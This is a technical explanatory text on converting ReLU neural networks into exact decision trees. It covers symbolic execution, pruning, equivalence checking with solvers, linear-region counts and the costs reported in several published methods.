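In *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations*, Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023) derive the same tree through software analysis, then make it more compact. They call the result a typed affine decision structure (TADS). "Affine" means linear plus a constant, and the "type" is the number of inputs and outputs.

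The method for building the tree is symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols such as x₁ instead of particular numbers and records the conditions that lead to each outcome. It suits ReLU networks because they can be rewritten as programs with only assignments, linear arithmetic and if-then-else branches, as *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks* (Schlüter and Nolte, 2023) explains. *Towards formal explainability* (Schlüter, 2025) describes this rewriting as a change from a form organised by the flow of data, which runs fast on graphics cards, to one organised by the flow of control, which is easier to analyse formally.

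The symbolic execution keeps track of the part of the network still to run, the linear function computed so far, and the conditions collected so far. It starts with the identity function and no conditions. A weighted sum updates the function and adds no conditions. A ReLU splits the run into two copies. One copy adds the condition that the neuron's sum is at least zero and leaves the function unchanged. The other adds the condition that the sum is below zero and sets the neuron's entry in the function to zero. When the whole network has run, each copy holds the function for one leaf of the tree and the conditions for reaching that leaf. The function computed so far has the same role as Dᵢ. Schlüter and colleagues prove by a similar layer-by-layer argument that the resulting tree computes the same outputs as the network.

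Their running example is |x₁ − x₂|, which a network can compute as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the first neuron is on and the second is off, the conditions reduce to x₁ > x₂ and the function is x₁ − x₂. They count a sum of zero as on, so both neurons are on when x₁ = x₂, and no input turns both off. The algorithm above counts zero as off, so under its convention both neurons would be off when x₁ = x₂, and no input would turn both on. The output is 0 either way, but programs with different conventions can list different on/off patterns for the same network.

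Schlüter and colleagues compress the tree in two ways. They remove tests whose results follow from earlier ones, as Aytekin does, and they merge parts that compute the same function. After merging, several branches can lead to one node, so the structure is no longer strictly a tree. In the worked network, the full tree has seven tests and eight leaves. Removing the two tests for g that always come out as "on" leaves five tests and six leaves. Leaves 010 and 110 both return −0.5, so merging them reduces the number of leaves to five. The path to the merged leaf still identifies the activation pattern, but the leaf alone no longer does.

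Their program merges by rules of thumb, so it may miss some matches, and the same function can have several different TADS. Decision diagrams for digital circuits avoid this by fixing the order of the tests, so that two circuits are equivalent exactly when their diagrams are identical. Schlüter and colleagues reject this approach for neural networks because tests in later layers depend on earlier answers and almost never coincide. A fixed order would also typically make the structure far larger still.

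The method compares two networks by subtracting one TADS from the other. It attaches a copy of the second TADS to every leaf of the first and subtracts the leaf functions. If the result is zero everywhere, the networks are equivalent. Otherwise, the paths to the nonzero leaves describe exactly which inputs the networks treat differently. A similar calculation keeps only differences larger than a chosen tolerance. Composition also attaches copies of the second TADS to the leaves of the first, but it rewrites the second's tests and functions in terms of the first's inputs. The TADS for a whole network can therefore be built by joining small ones for its individual layers.

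Subtraction helps when a network changes after conversion. Suppose further training reduces the weight between h₁ and g in the worked network from 1 to 0.9. The old and new networks agree exactly where x₁ ≤ x₂, because h₁ is off there. They differ most, by 0.2, at the corner where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. The old tree therefore still describes the new network on the unit square if the guarantee's tolerance rises from zero to 0.2. But subtraction cannot show that the conversion program works, because both structures come from that program and may contain the same mistake.

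Schlüter and colleagues demonstrate these operations on two networks trained with different settings to compute a continuous version of XOR, a function that is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 if both are equal. The training task fixed the output only at the four corners of the unit square. The structure for the difference between the networks was about twice as large as the structure for each network alone. The outputs differed by more than 0.3 in only eight regions, all near the centre of the square and away from the corners. The researchers then turned each output into a class with a cut-off of 0.5. The classes matched at the centre, where the outputs had differed most, and differed mainly along the borders between the classes.

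Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that a plot would show much the same when there are only two inputs. The method is more useful than plotting when there are more inputs, but the structures can then become exponentially larger than the network. Schlüter and Nolte reduce this problem by extending TADS to partial symbolic execution, although a partial structure can only support a guarantee for the inputs it covers. *The power of typed affine decision structures* (Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues, 2023) uses the structures to verify networks, producing either a proof that a network has a desired property or a concise description of where it fails.

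The open-source library affinitree builds such trees from a file of network layers. One of its example networks classifies handwritten MNIST digits and has three hidden layers of five neurons each. The network takes seven principal components as input, each a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the tree tests these components rather than the pixels. An analyst who wants tests on pixels can add the calculation of the components as a linear first layer. This layer adds no tests because it has no ReLU, and it extends the guarantee from the seven components to the original image.

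## Pruning the tree and checking where it still matches the network

The construction draws both branches at every test, so the full tree has many paths that an analyst will want to remove. How the analyst chooses them determines the effect on D, the set of inputs the guarantee covers.

| What the analyst removes | Where tree and network still agree |
|---|---|
| Paths whose conditions contradict one another | Everywhere they agreed before |
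| Paths that no input in a stated box can follow | Everywhere inside the box |
| Paths that no input in a dataset follows | In every linear region that contains at least one of those inputs |

### Removing infeasible paths

Every condition on a path is a linear inequality, so linear programming can decide whether any input satisfies them all. Linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints, or shows that no point meets them. On path 100 of the worked network, h₁ is on and g is off, which requires x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 0. No input meets both conditions, so deleting the path changes no output, and D is still the whole plane.

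Solvers work with rounded numbers, so a very thin region can look empty. A program can guard against this by calculating the largest margin by which some input can meet every condition at once. For path 100 this margin is −0.25, which means that every input breaks at least one condition by 0.25 or more, so it is safe to prune the path. If the margin is within rounding error of zero, it is better to keep the path.

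The analyst can run these checks after building the tree or while building it. Nguyen and colleagues write out the rule for each leaf and then discard the contradictory rules. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers*, check before adding each branch. At each node, their program looks for a neuron that is on for some of the inputs that reach the node and off for others, and it splits on that neuron. In the worked network, the program would therefore not test g on the branches where h₂ is off. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the program splits on which output has the highest score, and it makes a leaf when the same output scores highest throughout the region.

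### Restricting the inputs to a box

Many features have natural limits, such as a pixel brightness between 0 and 1 or a sensor's fixed range. The analyst can add these limits to every linear program, which usually makes more paths infeasible. If x₂ never exceeds 0.5 in the worked network, only leaves 001, 101 and 111 remain, and two tests are enough to separate them. The smaller tree matches the network exactly for every input within the limits, including inputs never observed.

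A quicker check uses only the box. The smallest value of a weighted sum over a box occurs at a corner, and the signs of the weights show which one. If that value is positive, the neuron is on throughout the box. The check can miss infeasible paths because it ignores the earlier tests. Over the unit square, x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so the check cannot rule out path 100. But it never deletes a feasible path, so an analyst can use it first and run linear programs only for the paths it leaves undecided.

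The restriction can use any linear inequality, such as "the day's lowest temperature is no higher than its highest", so it doesn't have to be a box. The program should check that each input is within the limits before it uses the tree, because an input outside them still reaches a leaf and gets a number, with no sign that the number may be wrong. The analyst also needs to justify the limits. If they are just the lowest and highest values in the training data, the tree is still exact inside the box, but new inputs may well fall outside it.

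### Keeping only the patterns in the data

RENTT, the method of Monke and colleagues, builds only the paths that inputs in a given dataset follow. It first finds the on/off pattern of the first hidden layer for every input, creates nodes for the patterns that occur, and calculates the effective weights for each one. It then extends every input's pattern to the second layer, again creates nodes only for the patterns that occur, and continues through the remaining layers. Monke and colleagues call this "ante-hoc" pruning because it never builds the unwanted branches.

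Suppose the dataset for the worked network consists of four points:

| Input | Pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6) | 001 | 0.5 |
| (0.7, 0.1) | 101 | 1.7 |
| (0.5, 0.7) | 011 | 0.1 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 111 | 0.9 |

The program keeps four of the six feasible leaves. Each kept leaf is exact throughout its linear region, so one data point is enough to cover a whole region. The two missing leaves, 010 and 110, correspond to triangles near the corner (1, 1) with areas of 1/16 and 1/32, which together make up 3/32 of the unit square, or about 9.4%.

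The input (0.9, 0.8) lies in one of these triangles. The network turns g off and returns −0.5. In the pruned tree, the input passes the tests for h₁ and h₂ and reaches the test for g, which has no "off" branch. If the program keeps this test, it can report that the input has no path. If someone has removed the tests with only one branch, the input ends in the neighbouring leaf 111, which returns 2.5 − 4 × 0.8 = −0.7. Near the corner (1, 1), the error from using a neighbouring leaf grows to 1. An analyst should therefore remove a test only after a linear program has proved that it has one possible answer, not just because the data contained only one.

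Monke and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A new input with an unseen pattern has no path in the tree, and adding one requires the original network's weights, so the user must keep them. They note that deleting only impossible patterns would keep the tree exact for all inputs but take much more time and memory.

If the network is kept, the program can run it on any input that has no path in the tree, calculate the effective weights for that input and add the new path. The combined system's predictions then match the network's on every input. But anyone who approved the tree by reading it has not seen the new path, which may contain the behaviour they were looking for.

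### Estimating how many inputs have no path

In two dimensions we can calculate the missing area. With more features, it is usually easier to draw inputs that weren't used to build the tree and count how many have no path. We only need the network's activation patterns for this, not the correct answers.

If a share p of inputs has no path, the chance that n independent draws all have one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So if every draw has a path, we can say with 95% confidence that the share without one is at most about 3/n. The tree is exact wherever it has a path, so the same limit applies to how often it fails to match the network. If one draw has no path, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. Even if that path is then added to the tree, claiming the 3/n limit for the extended tree requires a new sample.

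The four-leaf tree shows how little a small sample can establish. If inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, 30 draws all land in the kept regions with probability (29/32)³⁰, or about 5%. An analyst who got this result would report an upper limit of about 10% on the share of inputs outside those regions, only just above the true 9.4%.

The original dataset also provides a rough estimate of the share of new inputs that will have no path, before anyone draws a new sample. This estimate, called the Good–Turing estimate, is the share of original inputs whose pattern occurs only once, since each of them would have had no path if it had been left out. Monke and colleagues' largest tree, for a dataset of 581,012 forest plots, has about 7.6 million nodes. A path through it has roughly 100 nodes, so the tree must contain more than 70,000 patterns, averaging at most about eight plots each. Many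 patterns probably occurred only once, in which case new plots would quite often lack a path.

The 3/n limit applies only to inputs from the same source as the sample. If new inputs to the worked network all had both features above 0.75, they would all fall in a missing region, and the uncovered share would rise from 9.4% to 100%. A hospital could cause this kind of shift without noticing by buying a new scanner. The draws must also be independent, and 1,000 frames from one video carry much less information than 1,000 separate images.

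The limit gives no protection against an attacker who chooses the inputs, because a single input inside a missing region is enough, however rarely that region comes up by chance. With access to the weights, the attacker can find such an input for the worked network by solving one linear program that minimises the sum for g where h₁ and h₂ are on.

### What a reported fidelity of 100% rests on

Nguyen and colleagues reported 100% fidelity on all twenty tasks, based on comparing the trees' outputs with the networks' on test data. Two tasks, in which a simulated sheepdog herds sheep, had no test data, so they drew random states within the limits of the environment. They also describe using C5's pessimistic method to prune the trees before the comparison, though this pruning is not guaranteed to keep a tree's outputs equal to the network's.

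Pessimistic pruning replaces a branch with a single leaf when the leaf's estimated number of errors is no higher than the branch's. *Using Only the Training Set from Which the Tree was Built* explains that C4.5, the forerunner of C5, treats the errors at a leaf as events in a series of trials and uses the upper confidence limit as the leaf's error rate. This penalises leaves with few training cases. Suppose two neighbouring leaves correctly assign ten and nine cases to class A, and a third correctly assigns one case to class B. At C4.5's usual setting, the estimate is about 3.3 errors for the three leaves but only 2.6 for one leaf labelled A. C4.5 therefore merges them, and the tree predicts A for every input in a region where the network predicts B. Merging is sure to preserve the predicted class only if all the leaves predict the same one, and even then it does not preserve the score.

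The published tree sizes give some idea of what the pruning did. On the two-class tasks, the exact trees still average 11 conditions per rule, the same as without pruning. Merging branches would have shortened some rules, so there was probably little or no merging on these tasks. But the number of rules is suspiciously low. On *wdbc*, a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, the trees average 11.4 rules. With 30 features, each of the 32 on/off combinations of the five neurons in the first hidden layer occurs for some input, unless the neurons' weights are linearly dependent, which is very unlikely after random initialisation. A tree that matched the network on every possible input would therefore need at least 32 rules.

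Some of the paths missing from those trees must be feasible. They may lie outside the normal range of the features, or they may have had no training cases. The tested trees therefore cover a smaller domain than the full conversion, and the 100% figure does not measure how much smaller. The *wdbc* test sets hold about 114 cases each, so a perfect score for one tree is compatible with disagreement with the network on up to 2.6% of similar inputs. The proof of the full conversion still holds, but it does not apply to the pruned trees outside the regions they kept.

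The results of Monke and colleagues need a similar reading. They report identical scores for tree and network on every dataset, for example 77% accuracy for both on the *Iris* flowers. Equal accuracy is weak evidence that the tree matches the network, because the two could make the same number of mistakes on different inputs, but they also report that the outputs match up to machine precision. However, they collected the activation patterns from both the training and the test data, so every test input was certain to have a path. The match therefore checks the program's arithmetic but cannot show how often a new input would have no path. Building the tree from the training data alone and counting the test inputs without a path would measure this.

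### Rounding near a boundary

Even a complete tree can send an input to a leaf that doesn't match the network's activation pattern, because the tree and the network round at different points. At (0.8, 0.2), the sum for h₂ is zero in exact arithmetic. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding the features and then subtracting 1 gives zero, so h₂ is off, but subtracting 1 from 0.8 and then adding 0.2 gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so h₂ is on.

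This does not change the output, because neighbouring leaf functions agree on their shared boundary, and leaves 101 and 111 both give 1.7 here. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) counts a neuron whose sum is zero as both on and off. But the explanations differ, since the output depends on x₁ in leaf 101 and not in leaf 111. Each explanation is correct on its own side of the boundary. A program should therefore record how close each sum on the path came to zero and, where one is within rounding error, show the explanations from both sides.

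Even when the network's output is continuous, a tiny difference in scores can change the predicted class if the top two are almost tied. Activation functions that jump, such as the step function, are riskier because neighbouring leaves may return quite different numbers. When testing a conversion, it makes sense to compare scores within a small tolerance and to list mismatched classes separately, along with the gap between the top two scores, because a mismatch with a wide gap points to a programming error.

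### Checking equivalence with a solver

Random tests can miss a small region, and rerunning the conversion program can repeat its mistakes. A solver that works from the original network avoids both problems. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) studies when the outputs of two ReLU networks differ by no more than a tolerance anywhere in a shared input space. The same condition works for a tree and a network, with the guarantee's e as the tolerance and D as the input space.

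The analyst can check one leaf at a time with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which determines whether any numbers satisfy a formula made of inequalities joined by "and" and "or". To describe a ReLU neuron with sum s and output z, the analyst writes that z is at least s, z is at least 0, and z equals either s or 0. The solver then searches the leaf's region for an input on which the network and the leaf function differ by more than e. If it finds none at any leaf, and the leaves together cover D, the guarantee holds.

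In the tidied four-leaf tree, leaf 111 has lost its test for g and accepts every input with x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1. With e set to 0.1, the solver could return (0.9, 0.8), where the two models output −0.5 and −0.7. Anyone can confirm this counterexample by running both models on it. A result of "no counterexample" requires more trust because it depends on the formula and the solver, including how the solver handles rounding.

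Checking equivalence can require a lot of computation. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* links the problem to NP-completeness by showing that an equivalence checker could also determine whether a ReLU network can violate a given set of linear constraints. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) found little earlier work on comparing two networks, and the most closely related method was restricted to binarized networks. It left more scalable encodings to future research. Later work such as *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) analyses the difference between two networks directly. This approach is better suited to comparing a network with its retrained version than with a tree, because a tree has no matching layers.

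### Proving properties on the tree

Once the tree is known to match the network, an analyst can prove facts about the network by checking each leaf. In the worked network, six small linear programs find the lowest and highest output in each region, which proves that the output stays between −0.5 and 2.5 on the unit square. On a tree pruned with data, the same procedure can lead to a false conclusion. All four leaves kept in the earlier example return values strictly above −0.5, so someone who checked only those leaves would conclude that the network never outputs −0.5, but it does on 9.4% of the square.

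Chang and colleagues tested whether such proofs are faster on a tree than on the network. They worked with controllers, which are networks that repeatedly read the state of a system and choose an action. Their theorem guarantees that the tree and the network choose the same action for every input, provided both break ties in the same way, but it does not cover the scores. They call the tree a soft decision tree because each node applies a logistic function, but each node then compares the function's output with 0.5, so it is an ordinary multivariate test.

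The researchers used two simulated tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection for reinforcement learning. In MountainCar, a weak car must build up speed in a valley to reach a hilltop, and the state consists of its position and velocity. In CartPole, a cart must keep a pole upright by moving left or right, and the state consists of four numbers. They trained networks of several sizes on each task and converted every one in under 60 seconds. They then tried to prove that the car reaches the hilltop within a set number of steps from any position in a small starting interval, and that the pole is still within 12 degrees of upright at the end. A proof covers only the formula as written, and the printed formula for CartPole has its inequality reversed, probably by mistake, so it describes a pole that has tilted by at least 12 degrees.

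The direct method puts all the time steps into one formula, with a copy of the controller for each step, and has a solver search for a starting state that leads to failure. For a MountainCar network with one hidden neuron, whose tree has three leaves, the solver handled up to 38 steps with the network and 64 with the tree within the 60,000-second limit. On CartPole, the solver did not get beyond ten steps with any controller.

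A second method advances one or two steps at a time. After each advance, it draws a box around all the states the system could have reached and continues from that box. This takes much less computation, but the boxes include states that the system cannot reach, and this excess accumulates over time. A proof that succeeds is still valid, but a proof can fail only because the boxes grew too large. With this method, the tree made verification up to 21 times faster on MountainCar over 200 steps and up to twice as fast on CartPole over 25 steps. The speedup grew with the number of layers.

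The speed-up comes from the tree's simpler formula. A network's formula needs an extra variable and an either/or choice for each hidden neuron at every time step. The tree tests the state directly, so its formula doesn't need the extra variables. In a small example from Chang and colleagues, a network has one hidden neuron that computes ReLU(x₁) and three actions with scores 0.001, 0 and x₁. The tree's formula is a single comparison that selects action 3 if x₁ is above 0.001 and action 1 otherwise.

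The gains are promising but come from two small tasks. Chang and colleagues ran both models through their own solver and left a fuller comparison with the best verification tools to future work, so a specialised network verifier might narrow or close the gap. They also suggest using the tree for the proof and the network for control, since the tree takes longer to choose an action as layers are added. The proof then applies to the running network only if rounding never changes the chosen action, which it can do when two actions are nearly tied.

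## How large the tree gets and what it costs to build

An analyst can estimate the size of an exact tree before building it, but the size depends on which paths the tree keeps. The full tree has one leaf for every on/off combination of the neurons. Removing infeasible paths leaves one leaf for every linear region, and data-driven pruning leaves one for every activation pattern that occurs in the data. For the same network, these three counts can differ by many orders of magnitude.

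### The full tree

Each ReLU neuron adds a level to the tree and doubles the number of branches. A network with m hidden neurons therefore becomes a full tree with 2^m leaves and 2^(m+1) − 1 nodes in total. Ten neurons give 1,024 leaves, 20 give about a million and 30 about a billion.

Monke and colleagues give a formula for the number of nodes at each level, but the printed version counts the constant 1 that carries the biases as an extra neuron. In their example, with hidden layers of two and three neurons, the formula gives 16 branches after the third test, but they list the correct number, 8.

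Build times follow the same pattern. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, their EC-DT algorithm took 1.94 seconds to convert a HIGGS network with 10 hidden neurons, 34 minutes with 20 and 24 days with 30. Every ten extra neurons multiplied the time by about 1,000, so it roughly doubled with each neuron. If this trend continued, 40 neurons would take about 67 years.

### Regions of a network with one hidden layer

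Inputs can reach far fewer leaves when the network has few features. With two features, each neuron in a single hidden layer is on to one side of a straight line and off to the other. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so 63 earlier lines divide the 64th into at most 64 pieces. Each piece cuts one region in two, so the 64th line adds at most 64 regions. Starting from one region, 64 lines make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 64) = 2,081 regions. Inputs can therefore reach at most 2,081 of the full tree's leaves, which number about 1.8 × 10^19.

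The same argument, applied one dimension at a time, gives the standard bound for m neurons and n features:

> C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of m. For 64 neurons and two features, the sum is 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081.

| Features | Most regions with 20 neurons | Most regions with 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 211 | 2,081 |
| 5 | 21,700 | 8.3 million |
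| 10 | 616,666 | 1.8 × 10^11 |
| 54 | 1,048,576 | 1.8 × 10^19 |

When there are at least as many features as neurons, the bound equals 2^m, so it gives no reduction. It is therefore useful for a controller that reads four sensors, but hardly ever for images or for tables with dozens of columns. The actual number of regions can also be smaller than the bound. If all 64 lines were parallel, they would make only 65 regions.

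### Deeper networks

In a deeper network, each region left by the first layer has its own second-layer tests, which are linear in the features. The same bound therefore applies within each region, and the bounds for the layers multiply. With two features and two hidden layers of five neurons, each layer contributes a factor of at most 1 + 5 + 10 = 16, so the network has at most 256 regions, compared with 1,024 leaves in the full tree. Where only one first-layer neuron is on, the second-layer boundaries are all parallel, so five neurons divide that region into at most six parts instead of 16.

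Adding layers can create many more regions than widening a single layer. Two ReLU neurons can compute the tent-shaped function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), which rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Passing the result through a second pair of the same neurons produces two tents, and a third pair produces four. Ten pairs, or 20 neurons, divide the interval into 1,024 linear pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons with one input makes at most 21. Monke and colleagues' observation that the number of leaves depends only on the total number of neurons holds for the full tree, but the number of regions that inputs can reach also depends on how the neurons are arranged in layers.

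Such large numbers require finely tuned weights. If the first tent peaked at 0.45 instead of 1, one neuron in the next pair would never switch on, and that pair would add no pieces. Aytekin's network fitted to y = x² has one input and two layers of two neurons. It could have up to 3 × 3 = 9 regions, but it has five.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) traces the first architecture-based bounds on the maximum number of regions to two 2014 papers, by Pascanu and colleagues and by Montúfar and colleagues. Serra and colleagues (2018) and others later improved these bounds. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) studied the average number of regions, which is closer to what an analyst needs to know than the maximum.

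### Finding the regions of a particular network

No fast method is known for computing the exact number of regions from a network's weights. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting them is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so a fast method would also solve a large class of counting problems that have no known fast solution. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether the network has more than one region is NP-hard. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can estimate the number to within an exponential factor. These results concern the worst case, and a program can still count the regions of a small network by finding them all.

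Published counts may also refer to different things, because Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a linear region in common use. Their example network has inputs x and y and two hidden layers of three neurons. Its full tree has 64 leaves, but only seven activation patterns occur. Two of these occur only on half-lines where y = 0, so only five cover any area. The seven patterns produce three different linear functions: 0, −x and −y. A tree for this network could therefore have 64 leaves, seven if the program removes infeasible paths, five if it also drops patterns without area, or three if it then merges leaves with the same function.

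Several methods list the regions without trying every on/off combination. Stargalla and colleagues cite four that start in one region and move to its neighbours until they find no new ones, the latest by Gaines and Bi (2026). One way to find a region's neighbours is to solve one linear program per neuron, which checks whether that neuron's boundary touches the region. The work then grows with the number of existing regions times the number of neurons. For 8.3 million regions and 64 neurons, this means 531 million linear programs, or about six days at one millisecond each. Other methods, including one by Serra and colleagues, count regions only within a bounded domain, which suits a guarantee that applies to a box.

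### Exact trees compared with C5 trees

Nguyen and colleagues compared exact trees with C5 surrogate trees on 20 tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of five neurons. The exact trees matched the networks in every test, but they had fewer rules than the C5 trees on only four tasks, the first four in this table.

| Task | Exact: rules | Exact: conditions per rule | C5: rules | C5: conditions per rule | C5: fidelity |
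|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 13.4 | 11.0 | 38.7 | 1.9 | 97.5% |
| *skin* | 28.9 | 11.0 | 48.3 | 2.6 | 91.9% |
| Shepherding, collecting | 232 | 9.0 | 791 | 5.0 | 94.2% |
| Shepherding, driving | 282 | 9.0 | 1,098 | 5.3 | 92.7% |
| HIGGS | 109.9 | 11.0 | 86.4 | 6.7 | 84.9% |
| *wine* | 27.4 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 94.5% |

The exact counts come from pruned trees, so trees that cover every possible input could be larger. The HIGGS count also contains an error, because Nguyen and colleagues report it as 109.90 with a standard deviation of zero, and whole-number counts can average 109.90 only if they vary. For *skin*, their discussion gives C5 a fidelity of about 86%, but their results table gives 91.9%.

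Slanted boundaries explain why C5 sometimes needs more rules. Suppose the network's boundary is the diagonal of a unit square. A single multivariate test reproduces it exactly, but a univariate tree has to approximate it with a staircase. A staircase of k equal steps misclassifies at least 1/(4k) of the square. Reducing the error to 1% therefore takes 25 steps and about 50 leaves, and reducing it to 0.1% takes ten times as many. With three features, the steps have to cover a surface, so the number of leaves grows with the square of the number of steps along each side.

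In P2, the network classifies inputs by whether x₁² + x₂² is at least 5. The boundary is an arc, which a few slanted lines can approximate closely. Nguyen and colleagues drew the data only from a band around this arc, where x₁² + x₂² is between 4 and 6. The band covers about 26% of the square of possible inputs. If C5 and the network agreed everywhere outside it, C5's fidelity over the whole square would be about 99.3%, compared with 97.5% within the band.

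Nguyen and colleagues recommend C5 when a straight boundary can separate the classes, as in the *occupancy* task. But the boundary's direction matters too, because C5 has to approximate a diagonal line with a staircase of splits. On *occupancy*, the C5 trees average only 1.2 conditions per rule, so a threshold on one feature probably separates most of the examples.

A tree with fewer rules can still have more conditions to read. Writing out every rule for P2 takes about 147 conditions with the exact tree and 74 with C5. The exact tree has fewer conditions than C5 only on the two shepherding tasks. Even there, the C5 rules contain fewer numbers, because each C5 condition has one threshold, while a condition in the exact tree can have four weights and a threshold. The exact tree's main advantage on these tasks is its fidelity.

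A third method in the same experiments, Extended C-Net, produces a smaller tree but doesn't guarantee fidelity. It trains C5 on the outputs of the last hidden layer instead of the raw features, then uses the network's weights to turn each threshold into a multivariate test. On the collecting task it reached 99.5% fidelity with 137 rules of 3.7 conditions each, much better than C5. On HIGGS it produced 43 rules, half as many as C5, but its fidelity was still only 86.8%.

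EC-DT's build time depends mainly on the number of neurons and does not grow with the number of examples, whereas C5 has to process every example. C5 took longer than EC-DT on *skin* and HIGGS, the largest datasets.

### What RENTT's savings depend on

A data-pruned tree has at most one leaf per input in the dataset, and each input adds at most about one node per hidden neuron. Its size is therefore at most roughly the number of inputs times the number of hidden neurons, or the size of the full tree if that is smaller.

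Monke and colleagues used hidden layers of eight and four neurons for eight of their datasets. The full tree for such a network has 8,191 nodes, but the pruned trees had between 39 and 398. The largest was for Car Evaluation, which has 1,728 examples. California Housing has twelve times as many examples, but its tree had only 159 nodes, so most of its examples must share a few patterns.

The Forest Cover Type dataset required a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. The pruned tree had 7,638,684 nodes, about 14% of the limit of 55.8 million, which is the number of examples (581,012) multiplied by the number of neurons (96). If each node stores one test on 54 features, the tree holds about 420 million numbers, or 3.4 GB at eight bytes per number. The network has fewer than 6,000 weights and biases. The lists of examples stored at the nodes take more memory, because each example is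 listed at almost 100 nodes.

Much of this tree consists of tests with only one branch, because every data point that reaches them gives the same result. If these were removed, every remaining test would have two branches, and the tree would have one fewer test than leaves. Since it has at most 581,012 leaves, it would then have fewer than 1.2 million nodes in total. Removing the one-branch tests would save memory, but they also provide a useful check by detecting inputs with unseen patterns.

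Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with EC-DT on three small datasets: Iris (150 examples), Diabetes Class (768 examples) and Car Evaluation. They plotted runtime and memory against the number of hidden neurons on logarithmic axes and fitted straight lines to the results for larger networks. The slope of each line is the exponent b in y = a × (neurons)^b, where y is runtime or memory.

| | RENTT | EC-DT |
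|---|---|---|
| Runtime exponent | 1.3 to 1.5 | 18.9 to 19.0 |
| Memory exponent | 1.7 to 1.9 | 8.6 to 8.7 |
| Extrapolated runtime at 10,000 neurons | 3 to 30 minutes | more than 10^57 seconds |
| Extrapolated memory at 10,000 neurons | 31 to 630 GB | at least 2 × 10^23 GB |

All the figures for 10,000 neurons are extrapolations from the fitted lines. Monke and colleagues could not have tested the upper end of RENTT's range, because their workstation had 96 GB of memory.

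A formula with a fixed exponent also cannot describe EC-DT's runtime, which doubles with every neuron. On logarithmic axes, the slope of that runtime curve is 0.69 times the number of neurons, so a slope of 19 is correct only at about 27 neurons. The extrapolation therefore greatly understates the runtime for larger networks. If the runtime kept doubling up to 10,000 neurons, the number of seconds would have about 3,000 digits instead of 58.

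The more serious problem with the comparison is that the programs' trees cover different sets of inputs. On Iris, RENTT's tree has at most 150 leaves, even for a network with 10,000 neurons, because it includes only the paths taken by the dataset's 150 flowers. EC-DT considers every on/off combination of the neurons. For a fixed dataset, the number of nodes in RENTT's tree grows at most in proportion to the number of neurons. If each node stores the effective weights of a whole layer, it also gets larger as the layer gets wider, so memory should grow roughly with the square of the number of neurons. The measured exponents of 1.7 to 1.9 are consistent with this.

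Much of RENTT's advantage therefore comes from covering fewer inputs. With 12 neurons, following only the Iris data reduces the tree from 8,191 nodes to 114, regardless of how efficient the code is. The stored effective weights also save RENTT some time, but the published comparison does not separate the two effects. A fairer test would give both programs the same list of patterns or require both to keep every feasible path.

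The extrapolated memory figures also apply only to datasets of similar size. With 10,000 neurons, the tree for Forest Cover Type could have up to 5.8 billion nodes. Storing one test per node would take up to 2.6 TB, about four times the top of the published range.

### Estimating the cost before building

Suppose a bank has a network with 12 features and hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. The full tree has 2^24 (16.8 million) leaves. The upper bound on the number of regions is 16.6 million, so removing infeasible paths may save very little. Each node stores a test of 13 numbers, so the full tree takes up about 3.5 GB. At the speed Nguyen and colleagues measured, it would take about nine hours to build, so converting the network for every possible input is realistic.

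The data-pruned tree has at most 50,000 × 24 = 1.2 million nodes and needs no more than about 125 MB. The analyst can get a better estimate by running the network on all the applications and counting the different activation patterns, which takes seconds and doesn't require building the tree. The analyst can also count the patterns in half the data to see how many the other half adds. If it adds hardly any, the tree has nearly stopped growing. If it almost doubles the count, more data would make the tree much larger, and many new applicants would have no path in the current one.

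The analyst can also use the stated limits of the features to find neurons that need no test. Finding five such neurons would reduce the maximum number of leaves from 16.8 million to 524,288.

Another option is to shrink the network before converting it. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes several ways to do this for networks too large to include in an optimisation problem. Pruning removes single weights, usually the smallest, or whole neurons. Distillation trains a smaller network to copy the original. Removing a neuron halves the number of leaves in the full tree, but removing single weights generally leaves the number of tests unchanged. With any of these methods, the tree is guaranteed to match only the smaller network.

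### Running the finished tree

Aytekin argues that a tree takes less computation to run than the network it was converted from, but more memory, and gives counts for two toy networks. For y = x², the five-leaf tree stores 14 numbers and the network 13. The tree makes an average of 2.6 comparisons, followed by one multiplication and one addition, while the network makes four comparisons and 16 multiplications and additions. The average of 2.6 weights every leaf equally, and it falls to about 2.5 for inputs spread evenly over the training range.

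The other toy network separates two interlocking half-moons of points using two features. Aytekin reports that the tree stores 39 numbers and takes 8.2 multiplications and additions, while the network stores 15 numbers and takes 25 operations. These operation counts exaggerate the tree's advantage. The tree makes 4.1 tests on average, and each one, such as −0.98x − 0.49y + 0.95 > 0, takes two multiplications and two additions, for a total of about 16 operations. The network's count would be 20, not 25, under the counting method that gives 16 for the y = x² network.

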